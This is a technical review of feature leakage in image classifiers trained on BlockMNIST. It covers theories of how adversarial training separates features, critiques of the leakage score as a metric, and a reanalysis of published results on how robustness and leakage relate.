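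In a second experiment, with 50,000 hidden neurons, they looked at the weights. After adversarial training, the neurons that aligned with a single position had large output weights, and most of the biases $b$ were negative, which creates a silent range. These observations fit the conjecture but don't prove it.

### When robustness gives no reason to separate

In the same model, adversarial training with a small enough budget should leave leakage in place. If each block is a single number, noise of strength $\eta$ can move every coordinate by up to $\eta$, and so can an L-infinity attack with budget $\eta$. The margin is measured at the worst case for both, so Theorem 1 also covers adversarial training with L-infinity budgets below $1/(10d)$, which is 0.01 for ten coordinates. At these budgets, a network with the largest worst-case margin still leaks fully.

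The thresholded network has no advantage at somewhat larger budgets either. At a budget of 0.1, the worst attack leaves the summing network with a score of 0.102 and the thresholded network with 0.027. The thresholded network is therefore certainly not the best possible at that budget, though the summing network may not be either.

The summing network's robustness also depends on the number of possible positions, $n$. Its limits are $1/n$ in L-infinity and $1/\sqrt{n}$ in L2, while no classifier can exceed 0.5 and 0.707. With two positions, as in BlockMNIST, the summing network reaches both of these maximums, and its worst-case margin is more than twice that of thresholded pairs at every L-infinity budget below 0.5. Taken literally, the model predicts that adversarial training on two positions would preserve leakage, yet the adversarially trained BlockMNIST networks had clean null blocks.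 Real digits vary in shape and spread over many pixels, which probably gives attackers many more ways to exploit faint traces than one number per position does. The ten-coordinate case shows that robustness can favour separate detectors, but it does not fully explain the BlockMNIST result.

A large budget also doesn't force the leaked gradient to zero. Suppose we add $0.01\,s$ to the sum in the thresholded network's formula. At a budget of 0.35, the worst attack lowers the original sum to 0.75, and the added term can subtract less than 0.01 from that, so the network is still robust. But its gradient is now slightly above zero at all the empty positions. Because the network is robust at that budget even with this small leak, only training's tendency to increase margins can remove it.

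### How far real training follows the theory

Theorem 1 describes an infinitely wide network as training time goes to infinity. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) proved a weaker result for finite networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin keeps growing during training and converges to its value at a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum but need not be the overall maximum. A finite network could therefore settle on a solution other than the summing one.

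Convergence can also be very slow. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) works through an example with two training points, a linear classifier and an L-infinity budget of 1/4. The direction of the weights approaches the robust max-margin solution, but the remaining distance after $t$ steps is roughly $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which gives about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. The width-10,000 experiment is therefore important because it shows the predicted gradients in a network of finite size after a finite amount of training.

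The simplified model also has a single score for two classes. It can explain why a score responds to empty positions, but not why a logit responds to another class's features.

### Feature averaging

Later work has shown that ordinary training tends to merge features in more general settings too. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied two classes that each consist of several clusters of images, with cluster centres of length 1 at right angles to each other. For example, one class could consist of cars, ships and trucks, all labelled only "vehicle".

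They compared two explicit classifiers. One has a neuron for each class, pointing in the average direction of its clusters, and the other has a neuron for each cluster. Both are accurate on clean data. With $K$ clusters, the averaging classifier can be fooled at an L2 budget of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, while the classifier with separate neurons is robust up to about 0.707 for any $K$. This robustness requires the neurons to raise their ReLU outputs to at least the second power, which suppresses weak responses. The ten-coordinate example follows the same pattern, with $1/\sqrt{5}$ for its five positions.

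Min and Vidal proved these limits for the two classifiers but only conjectured that training finds those classifiers. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) then proved that gradient descent does produce the average in a similar setting where only the first layer learns. After training, every neuron's weights are close to an equal mix of all the cluster centres of its class. The proof requires the number of input dimensions to grow at least like $k^{10}$ for $k$ clusters, or something like ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. This condition seems much stricter than necessary, because the averaging also appeared in their simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

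Both papers study robustness and do not measure leakage, but the two are directly connected. A neuron that averages the clusters of its class has a gradient that points toward all of their centres, including those of clusters the current image doesn't belong to. In the vehicle example, the score for a photograph of a car would respond to faint traces of a ship.

More detailed labels can also separate the features, without adversarial training. Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training learns one cluster per neuron if the labels name the cluster instead of only the class. To test this, they divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and retrained the last layers of a ResNet18 with either two labels or ten. The weights trained with two labels lined up about equally with all five classes in a group, while those trained with ten lined up with one class each. The rest of the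 network had already learned from CIFAR-10, so this test covers only the final stage. They also trained whole networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and those trained with ten labels resisted L2 attacks on the two-group task better than those trained with two.

But detailed labels don't guarantee separation. Li and colleagues constructed a network that classifies all the clusters almost perfectly and still has the poor robustness of the averaging network, though gradient descent happens not to produce it. Min and Vidal achieved separation another way, by replacing ReLU with a steeper function that suppresses a neuron's response to inputs pointing away from its own direction. They support the claim that this works in training with a partial analysis and experiments.

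### Feature purification

The nearest thing to a proof of Conjecture 1 is older than the conjecture. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, assumed that each image combines a small number $k$ of patterns from a dictionary of $d$ patterns, plus noise, and that the label depends on a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. They proved that after ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, where $M_j$ is a pattern and $w^\star_{j'}$ is the importance of pattern $j'$ for the label:

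$$w_i \;\approx\; M_j \;+\; \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}$$

Here $\Theta(k/d)$ means a quantity about the size of $k/d$. Each of these neurons has mostly learned one pattern but also contains a trace of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture builds up because each training step moves a neuron in directions that correlate with the label on average, and every pattern correlates with the label a little. Ordinary training doesn't remove the mixture because a clean image contains few patterns and so barely activates it. An attack that adds a little of every pattern activates it strongly.

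Adversarial training shows the network such images, and the mixture then raises the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training on a one-step attack similar to FGSM makes the network accurate against nearly all attacks within a certain L2 budget, while changing only a small part of the weights. They describe this as purifying features that were already mostly right. Their target function has the same structure as the one in Conjecture 1, with a pair of thresholded neurons for each pattern. Their theorem guarantees that the final network is robust but doesn't determine its exact weights.

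In experiments on CIFAR-10, a 34-layer ResNet had more than 80% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised its robust accuracy above 42%, while clean accuracy stayed above 65% and most neurons' weights barely changed direction.

The two theories differ on how much ordinary training leaks. In the ten-coordinate case, the network sums all the positions equally, while in Allen-Zhu and Li's setting each neuron mostly learns one pattern, with only a trace of the rest. Noise probably accounts for much of the difference. Theorem 1 assumes very little noise, so summing does no harm. Allen-Zhu and Li allow noise as large as the signal, and a plain sum would collect enough of it to reduce even clean accuracy. In their setting, noise therefore already pushes ordinary training towards learning separate patterns.

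### Dropping weak features

Adversarial training can also change which features a network learns. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, modelled images made of patches, where a few patches contain a strong feature of the class and many contain a weak one. Under ordinary training, the network mainly learns the weak feature, because the many patches containing it have a larger combined effect on the weights.

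Adversarial training with a one-step attack begins the same way. But once the network relies heavily enough on the weak feature, the attack can erase that feature from every patch, and the network's reliance on it stops growing. The attack can only slightly reduce the strong feature, so the network keeps relying on it more, and it eventually dominates. In a simulation with one strong and 15 weak patches, robust accuracy stayed at zero until the network switched to the strong feature, at about the 150th pass through the data. The proof covers a two-layer network, and Li and Li name deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as open problems.

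This mechanism doesn't explain the ten-coordinate result, where all five positions carry equally strong signals and none is worth dropping. The summing network is fragile because of how it combines the signals.

Recent work describes a similar pruning in terms of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and one feature can partly activate another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small model networks. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi gave such a network 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, to store in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. But the strong features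 were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the network's task was to reconstruct its input, so the result may not carry over to classifiers.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that, in networks ranging from a single layer to ResNet18, the effect of adversarial training with PGD shifted from reducing the number of features toward increasing it as capacity grew. The ten-coordinate example suggests a possible reason, since the leaking network needs only two kinds of neuron and the thresholded one needs ten.

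## Turning leakage into a number

None of these theories predicts how much a particular trained network will leak, so researchers have to measure it. In 2021, Shah and colleagues used the share of top-ranked pixels that lay in the null block and called it a proxy. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed the leakage score, which measures the size of the attributions on the null block instead of their rank.

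### The leakage score

Write $x_n$ for the pixels of the null block and $f$ for the network's output. The score is

$$M_{\text{leakage}} = \mathbb{E}\,\left\| \, x_n \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x_n)}{\partial x_n}\, d\alpha \, \right\|_2$$

The expression inside the norm is the integrated-gradients attribution of each null pixel, along a path that fades the null block in from black. The L2 norm combines these attributions into one number per image, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that number over the test images.

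If three null pixels have attributions of 0.3, −0.4 and 1.2 and the rest have none, the image's value is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44} = 1.3$. Averaging it with a second image's value of 0.7 gives a score of 1.0. Yang and colleagues treat zero as the ideal, because the null block should contribute nothing to the prediction.

Because the baseline is black, the score covers only the null pattern's bright lines and misses any sensitivity in the dark gaps between them.

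The baseline's colour also matters. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two MNIST networks that give identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients produces different maps for the two, because zero is black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. With a black baseline for both, the maps agree. A leakage score is therefore comparable between studies only if they use the same baseline colour.

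### Ranking and size

The 2021 measure has different weaknesses. A BlockMNIST image has 1,568 pixels, so the top 5% are 78 pixels. If the gradient is 1 on 100 digit pixels and 0.9 on 100 null pixels, all of the top 78 are digit pixels. The null block's share is then zero, although the network is almost as sensitive to the null block as to the digit. If the gradient is instead 1 on only 20 digit pixels, 0.001 on 100 null pixels and zero elsewhere, the null block holds 58 of the top 78 pixels, or 74%, though its gradients are negligible.

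The two groups also measured different maps. Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients. Shah and colleagues preferred plain gradients because, in earlier tests, integrated gradients and some other methods had produced much the same maps after researchers randomized the network's weights or the training labels. Such maps are a poor basis for comparing networks because they hardly change when the network does.

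The leakage score does take size into account, but size isn't always meaningful. Halving all the logits halves every attribution, and so halves the score. The predictions stay the same, since the largest logit is still the largest, and the same attacks succeed on the same images. Only the confidence changes. With two classes, logits of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of 98%, while 2 and 0 give it 88%.

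Yang and colleagues' scores run from about 2.3 to 4.3, so halving the logits of their worst network would give it the best score. Training methods that penalize large gradients also favor smaller logits, so part of any improvement in the score could come just from the smaller scale.

The L2 norm causes further trouble, because it ignores signs and depends on how many pixels share a contribution. The following cases assume a logit that is a weighted sum of the null pixels plus a part that depends only on the digit:

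| Attributions on the null block | Leakage score | Change in the logit after blanking the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 on one pixel, −1.5 on another | 2.12 | 0 |
| 1.5 on one pixel | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.015 on each of 100 pixels | 0.15 | −1.5 |

The score is highest where blanking the block has no effect, so it ranks these cases in the wrong order as a measure of how much the null block contributes to the output. A measure of sensitivity can reasonably count the first case, since changing either pixel alone would move the logit.

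### A function shared by all the logits

The score can also change without any change in the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla_x f_i(x) + \nabla_x g(x)$$

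The softmax cancels $g$, whatever function it is.

Suppose a network gives logits of 2, 1 and 0 that don't depend on the null block. If we add three times the brightness of one white null pixel to each logit, the logits become 5, 4 and 3. The probabilities are still 67%, 24% and 9%, but the leakage score of every class rises from 0 to 3.

The same trick can hide a real effect. If a white null pixel raises the logit for the digit 3 by 2 and doesn't change the others, subtracting twice the pixel's brightness from all the logits brings its attribution for 3 to zero. The pixel still makes a 3 more probable, because it now lowers all the other logits.

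Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They summed the activity at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer. The heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

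Lerma and Lucas altered the network by hand, but they noted that the same distortion could arise unintentionally, since the loss has no gradient with respect to the added term. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless look orderly. They proposed that a logit also roughly estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how typical the image is of its class. On CIFAR-100, they found that training a ResNet18 to make this estimate more accurate improved its gradient maps but reduced its accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

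Rearranging the softmax formula splits every logit into two parts:

$$f_i(x) = \log p_i(x) + \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

The second part is the same for all classes, and Srinivas and Fleuret interpret it as an estimate of how typical the image is of the whole dataset. The null pattern appears in every BlockMNIST image, so all of a network's logits might respond to it without affecting the classification.

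The split also complicates Yang and colleagues' evidence for their training method, the marginal-density penalty, which keeps the gradient of the second part small. Subtracting the second part from every logit would reduce the penalty to zero without changing any probabilities. A lower leakage score after such training could therefore come partly from a change that doesn't affect how the network classifies.

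### Which class and which path

The formula has no class index, so it doesn't specify which logit to use. A network for ten digits has ten logits, and the score could use the logit of the correct class, that of the predicted class, or some combination of all ten. The choice matters because a score based on one logit misses responses to the features of other classes, which are central to Yang and colleagues' explanation of leakage.

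The path is ambiguous too. The formula contains only null pixels, so taken literally, it fades in the null pattern on an otherwise black picture. Standard integrated gradients would fade in the whole image and then keep only the attributions on the null block. A third option is to leave the digit at full brightness and fade in only the null pattern.

These options can give very different results. Suppose the logit is $n(1-s)$, where $n$ measures the null pattern, $s$ measures the digit, and both rise from 0 to 1 with brightness. The logit then depends on the null pattern only when the digit is incomplete. The null pattern's attribution is 1 if the digit is absent along the path, 0.5 if both fade in together, and 0 if the digit is present throughout. The value of 0 matches the effect of blanking the null block of a real image, which leaves the logit unchanged.

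Yang and colleagues do not specify the class and leave the path unclear. Comparisons among their own networks are still fair if they treated every network the same way, but another group could follow the formula and get different numbers.

### Uninformative regions that help

More fundamentally, it may be wrong to assume that a good network's attributions on the null block should be zero. Suppressor variables, long known in statistics, carry no information about the target themselves but help a model use a variable that does.

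*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example. The model receives two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a disturbance. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two inputs look equally important, although $x_2$ is unrelated to $s$. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as collider bias, in which two independent causes become linked once their common effect is known. If $x_1$ is 5, learning that $d$ is 2 reveals that $s$ is 3.

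Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to know a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. In photographs, the lighting or an object that partly covers the animal can play the same role as age.

Haufe and colleagues list integrated gradients among the methods that give suppressors importance. Deleting a feature and measuring the drop in accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a model without $x_2$ predicts worse. Such a test would confirm that $x_2$ is important, and a user might still wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is related to the target.

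The null pattern fits their broad definition of a suppressor. It is unrelated to the class but related to the digit's position, because the digit is never where the pattern is. A network could use this to correct false readings. Suppose its digit detector gives a false reading of 0.3 on the null pattern, and another neuron detects the pattern and subtracts 0.3. The null block then adds nothing to the logit, as desired. But if the two neurons respond to different lines, some pixels have positive attributions and others negative ones, and the leakage score is above zero. The first row of the table above could describe a network that corrects itself in this way.

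Nobody has shown that BlockMNIST networks do this, and the 2021 blanking test suggests that they did not need the null pattern to classify the images correctly.

Gjølbye and colleagues' remedy, PatternLocal, starts from an ordinary attribution map and identifies which inputs vary together with the model's output in similar images. They tested it on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), an image benchmark. In one of its tasks, shapes like Tetris pieces appear at random positions and angles on a noisy background. The shapes determine the class, so the informative pixels are known exactly. PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than the established methods on the non-linear tasks.

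But PatternLocal wouldn't work for measuring leakage. The null pattern is identical in every image that has it in the same place, so its pixels can't vary with the output there, and the method would report zero leakage for any network. PatternLocal corrects the map to help people learn about the data, whereas leakage is a property of the network. This is also the main difficulty in applying Haufe and colleagues' criticism here. They want an attribution to imply a statistical link between the feature and the target, but a leakage test has to detect responses to features that have no such link.

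### Bright lines

Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so bright structures may receive high attributions regardless of what the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training networks on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it informative about the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it appeared on none.

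The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, fell from 0.92 on test images similar to the training images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A good attribution method should therefore have given the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all five attribution methods and all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not. With integrated gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained 2%.

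They then reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had the high values. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But for the networks trained on watermarked images, integrated gradients now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present.

The null pattern consists of bright lines on black, so salience probably explains some of its attribution. It can't explain all of it, because integrated gradients left the same lines dark on BlockMNIST-Top. Clark and colleagues also studied networks with only ordinary training, on photographs. Their result is mainly a reason not to read much into a score above zero, or into a small difference between two networks.

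### Better tests

The most direct improvement is to change the null block and see what happens to the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend judging such tests by probabilities or accuracy, because a change in one logit may come from the part that all the logits share. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, use a comparison of this kind. They divide an image into a signal, which contains all the information about the class, and a distractor, which contains none. They then replace the distractor and add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. For BlockMNIST this gives

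$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| p(x) - p(\tilde x) \big\|_1$$

where $\tilde x$ is the image with a different null block. If the probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the result is 0.2. This measure needs no baseline, path or choice of class, and adding a function to all the logits doesn't affect it.

Bhalla and colleagues warn that blanking can produce images unlike any the network was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. For example, a classifier may mislabel a picture of a camel when the sky is painted over, even though it never relied on the sky. A BlockMNIST image with an empty half is unfamiliar in the same way. A version of the dataset with several null patterns, assigned at random regardless of class, would avoid this because researchers could swap one familiar pattern for another.

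Probabilities also have a drawback, because they barely change when a network is very confident. If the gap between two logits shrinks from 9 to 7, the probability of the leading class falls only from 99.99% to 99.91%. Differences between logits show such changes clearly, and a function shared by all the logits cancels out of them, as it does with probabilities. A thorough test would report these differences for every pair of classes.

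Logit differences still depend on scale, so they need normalizing. Clark and colleagues' ratio normalizes them, because halving the logits halves both its numerator and its denominator. On BlockMNIST, where the null block is half of the image, the ratio would be 0 if the null block received no attribution, 1 if both blocks received equal attribution and 2 if the null block received all of it. The ratio can also rise because attributions on the digit have fallen, so the unscaled values should appear beside it.

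None of these replacements tests for leakage in its original sense, sensitivity to features that are absent from the image. To test for that, one could draw a faint digit of another class in the null block, raise its brightness step by step and record the brightness at which the probabilities begin to shift. A network that sums the evidence from both blocks should respond to the faintest strokes, while one with thresholds, like the network in Shah and colleagues' conjecture, should respond only once the digit is fairly bright.

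## Robust models that still leak

Yang and colleagues measured the leakage score of eight networks trained on BlockMNIST in different ways, and how well each network resisted attacks. Readers can therefore check whether the more robust networks also leak less.

### Eight ways to train a network

All eight were MLPs with two hidden layers. Yang and colleagues attached a null block to every MNIST image, so the networks had to tell ten digits apart, and trained each one for 80 epochs, or passes through the training images. One network had ordinary training. Two had adversarial training with L-infinity attacks, one using FGSM and the other PGD. The other five had ordinary training with a modification:

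- Softplus activations replace the sharp corner of ReLU with a smooth curve.
- The Hessian penalty keeps second derivatives small, so that the input gradient changes slowly as the image changes.
- The input-gradient penalty keeps the input gradient of the labelled class's output small.
- IG-SUM penalizes integrated-gradient attributions along a path from the clean image to an attacked version of it.
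- The marginal-density penalty is Yang and colleagues' own method.

They then attacked every network with 20 steps of PGD at a step size of 0.01, once with an L2 budget of 0.3 and once with an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

| Training | Leakage score | Robust accuracy, L2 | Robust accuracy, L-infinity | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 73.57% | 0.00% | 99.12% |
| Softplus activations | 3.533 | 67.95% | 0.02% | 98.52% |
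| Hessian penalty | 4.258 | 80.06% | 0.00% | 98.48% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 83.46% | 21.14% | 94.56% |
| IG-SUM | 3.497 | 82.11% | 22.73% | 92.87% |
| Marginal-density penalty | 2.259 | 85.41% | 29.36% | 93.05% |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 3.324 | 87.48% | 0.00% | 99.02% |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 2.313 | 92.75% | 28.05% | 98.97% |

The input-gradient penalty raised L2 robust accuracy from 73.57% to 83.46% and L-infinity robust accuracy from 0 to 21.14%, but lowered the leakage score only about 5%, from 3.657 to 3.461. IG-SUM had much the same effect. FGSM training gave the second-best L2 robust accuracy but still left the leakage score at 3.324. PGD training lowered it to 2.313, 37% below the score under ordinary training. Yang and colleagues concluded that "adversarial robustness is not a sufficient condition for suppressing feature leakage".

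The Hessian penalty made the network more robust to L2 attacks but also gave it the highest leakage score, 4.258. Because neither this penalty nor softplus reduced leakage much, Yang and colleagues ruled out high curvature of the network's output as the cause. The ten-coordinate example from Shah and colleagues' theory suggests that low curvature could increase leakage. In that example, the summing network is linear over the range of normal images, so it has no curvature there, and it leaks fully. The thresholded network avoids leakage by bending sharply at each threshold, which a curvature penalty would discourage. The Hessian-penalized network's high score fits this account, although it comes from one network.

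In the table, more robust networks usually leak less. Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between leakage score and L2 robust accuracy is −0.83, where −1 would mean that the more robust of any two networks always leaked less.

Differences in clean accuracy also make the networks harder to compare. The input-gradient penalty raised the error rate on unattacked images from 0.88% to 5.44%, and each of these errors also lowers robust accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under attack. For L2 attacks, this share is 94% for PGD training and 92% for the marginal-density penalty, which both score about 2.3. It is 88% for FGSM training, the input-gradient penalty and IG-SUM, which all score between 3.3 and 3.5. On these numbers alone, leakage might fall sharply once a network is robust enough.

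### Larger networks

Results for two convolutional networks make that explanation less likely. Yang and colleagues also applied the penalties to VGG11, which has 11 layers, and ResNet18, and tested both with the L2 attack. They used two versions of the marginal-density penalty, a numerically stable one and a faster approximation of it.

| Network and training | Leakage score | Robust accuracy, L2 | Clean accuracy |
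|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, ordinary | 3.418 | 79.54% | 99.18% |
| VGG11, input-gradient penalty | 3.792 | 84.72% | 97.35% |
| VGG11, marginal-density, stable | 2.878 | 84.75% | 96.63% |
| VGG11, marginal-density, fast | 2.899 | 87.79% | 97.74% |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 4.113 | 39.46% | 99.48% |
| ResNet18, input-gradient penalty | 3.969 | 89.69% | 97.94% |
| ResNet18, marginal-density, stable | 3.057 | 89.93% | 99.16% |
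| ResNet18, marginal-density, fast | 3.408 | 86.67% | 96.29% |

On VGG11, the input-gradient penalty made the network more robust and raised the leakage score by 11%. On ResNet18, it raised robust accuracy from 39.46% to 89.69% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, while the leakage score fell by less than 4%. The ResNet18 result is the paper's best evidence that robustness and leakage can coexist, because the network was fragile at this perturbation budget without the penalty and had much room to improve.

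The table also contains two pairs of networks with the same design and nearly equal robust accuracy. On VGG11, the input-gradient penalty and the stable marginal-density penalty gave robust accuracies of 84.72% and 84.75%, but leakage scores of 3.792 and 2.878. On ResNet18, the same two penalties gave 89.69% and 89.93%, with scores of 3.969 and 3.057. In both pairs, the marginal-density network scores roughly a quarter lower. Part of that difference may not be a real reduction in leakage, since the marginal-density penalty can lower the score by changing a part that all the logits share. But the pairs show that L2 robust accuracy at this budget doesn't determine the leakage score.

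One more experiment separates the two properties within a single method. The marginal-density penalty measures the size of a gradient by its $p$-norm, which Yang and colleagues varied on BlockMNIST from $p = 1.2$ to $p = 2.8$:

$$\|g\|_p = \big(|g_1|^p + |g_2|^p + \dots + |g_n|^p\big)^{1/p}$$

A small $p$ heavily penalizes having many weak gradients, while a large $p$ mostly penalizes the few largest ones. Smaller values of $p$ reduced leakage more, while larger values gave higher robust and clean accuracy. This is plausible if attacks mostly exploit the strongest gradients while leakage consists of many weak ones spread over the null block. In that case, a training method can remove much of what an attacker would use and still leave most of the leakage.

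### How demanding the attacks were

An L2 budget of 0.3 is small for these images. Spread evenly over 100 pixels, it changes each by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary MLP already withstood perturbations within this budget on nearly three quarters of the test images. Shah and colleagues trained their L2-robust networks with budgets between 2 and 4, which are 7 to 13 times as large.

The L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows the attacker much larger changes. Changing all 1,568 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 size of $0.3\sqrt{1568}$, about 11.9. The L2 budgets of 2021 lie in the wide gap between the two tests, and nobody knows how the 2024 networks would do at an L2 budget of 2.

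No network did well on the L-infinity test. The best robust accuracy was 29.36%, and even the PGD-trained network failed on 72% of the images. The network with the input-gradient penalty got four images in five wrong under attack, so it is robust only by comparison with an ordinary network, which gets every image wrong. The leakage score is an average over all test images, so it can't show whether the images classified correctly under attack are the ones with little leakage. Computing the score separately for those images would be easy, and it would be better evidence than the overall average of whether robustness and leakage coexist.

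The attack may not have used its full budget either. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so an attack that starts from the clean image can't reach the limit of 0.3. A random start doesn't solve the problem, because a pixel that starts at −0.3 when the attacker needs it at 0.3 can get only to −0.1. The same limit applies to the L2 attack if its steps also have a length of 0.01. The true robust accuracies at a budget of 0.3 are therefore probably lower than those in the table.

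Since all the networks faced the same attack, this matters less for comparing them, unless a penalty makes gradients less useful to the attacker without making the network harder to fool. Yang and colleagues checked for a similar problem on other datasets using AutoAttack, a stronger attack that combines several methods. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the robust accuracy of a ResNet18 with the marginal-density penalty only from 25.30% to 24.42%. They didn't report this test for BlockMNIST or for the input-gradient penalty.

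The results also have no error bars, so it is hard to know whether a change from 3.657 to 3.461 is more than chance. In 2026, Yang and colleagues again reported leakage scores on BlockMNIST, with 3.597 for ordinary training and 3.417 for IG-SUM, compared with 3.657 and 3.497 in 2024. The clean accuracies also differ, so these are probably new training runs, which give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. If scores typically vary by 0.06 to 0.08 between runs, the order of the three networks between 3.3 and 3.5 is uncertain. The drop of 1.344 from PGD training is far too large to be chance variation.

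### What the results refute

The 2024 results show that a network can be much more robust than an ordinary one and still leak substantially. The ResNet18 with the input-gradient penalty is a clear example at an L2 budget of 0.3. The evidence for L-infinity attacks is weaker because it comes from networks that fail on most images. The summing network adds some theoretical support, since it is robust and still leaks.

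The results support the claim that strong PGD training reduces leakage, because the PGD-trained MLP had a much lower score than the ordinary one and lost almost no clean accuracy. They don't show whether a network that is accurate under L2 attacks with a budget of 2 or more could still leak as much as an ordinary one.

Yang and colleagues trained the FGSM network on L-infinity attacks, but its accuracy under the L-infinity PGD test was 0.00%. Mądry and colleagues had described this overfitting to FGSM in 2017. The network's high leakage therefore shows that a failed attempt at L-infinity robustness doesn't remove leakage. The network is better evidence that a model can resist L2 attacks and still leak, because it was robust to small L2 changes and its leakage score was only 9% below that of ordinary training.

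### Why the networks of 2021 looked clean

Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had clean null blocks, even in integrated gradients maps. Differences in training methods explain most of the apparent conflict with the 2024 results. Every robust network in the 2021 BlockMNIST experiments was trained with PGD. The robust networks with high leakage scores in 2024 were trained with penalties or FGSM, which the earlier study didn't test.

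The PGD-trained MLP of 2024 still needs explaining, because its score of 2.313 is still 63% of the ordinary network's. The number of classes can't be the reason, because the 2021 maps were also clean with all ten digits. The kind of network can't be the reason either, because both groups used two-layer MLPs.

A weaker attack during training could be the reason. Yang and colleagues state the budget of their tests but not that of their adversarial training. If the training budget was also 0.3, it was twice the L-infinity budget of 0.15 that Shah and colleagues used for the digits 3 and 7. But a large budget has little effect if the attack doesn't use it. For their networks on real images, Shah and colleagues ran eight steps, each a quarter of the budget long, for a total length of twice the budget. If Yang and colleagues trained with steps like those of the 2024 test, their training attack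 would have been much weaker relative to its budget. Shah and colleagues also found on four real-image datasets that a larger training budget made the input gradients better at picking out useful pixels, so leakage on BlockMNIST may depend on the budget too.

We can't compare the robustness of the two sets of networks, because Shah and colleagues report training budgets for their BlockMNIST networks but no robust accuracies, and Yang and colleagues report robust accuracies but no training budget.

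The choice of norm probably doesn't explain the difference. For a small budget, an attack raises the loss by roughly the largest possible value of $\delta \cdot g$, where $g$ is the loss gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \delta \cdot g = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \delta \cdot g = \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

If the gradient is 1 on one digit pixel and 0 elsewhere, a leak that adds a gradient of 0.1 on one null pixel raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.1, but the length only from 1 to about 1.005. An L-infinity attacker therefore gains about 20 times as much from the leak as an L2 attacker with the same $\varepsilon$, so adversarial training against L-infinity attacks penalizes the leak more. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows the difference on a toy dataset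 with two inputs. In a region where the data leave the best classifier undetermined, the gradients were sparse (zero for some inputs) after training with L-infinity attacks but not after training with L2 attacks.

By this reasoning, the 2024 network, which was trained on L-infinity attacks, should have had a cleaner null block than the 2021 networks, which were trained on L2 attacks. But the 2021 networks also had clean null blocks, which suggests that a large enough budget can make up for the weaker pressure from L2 attacks.

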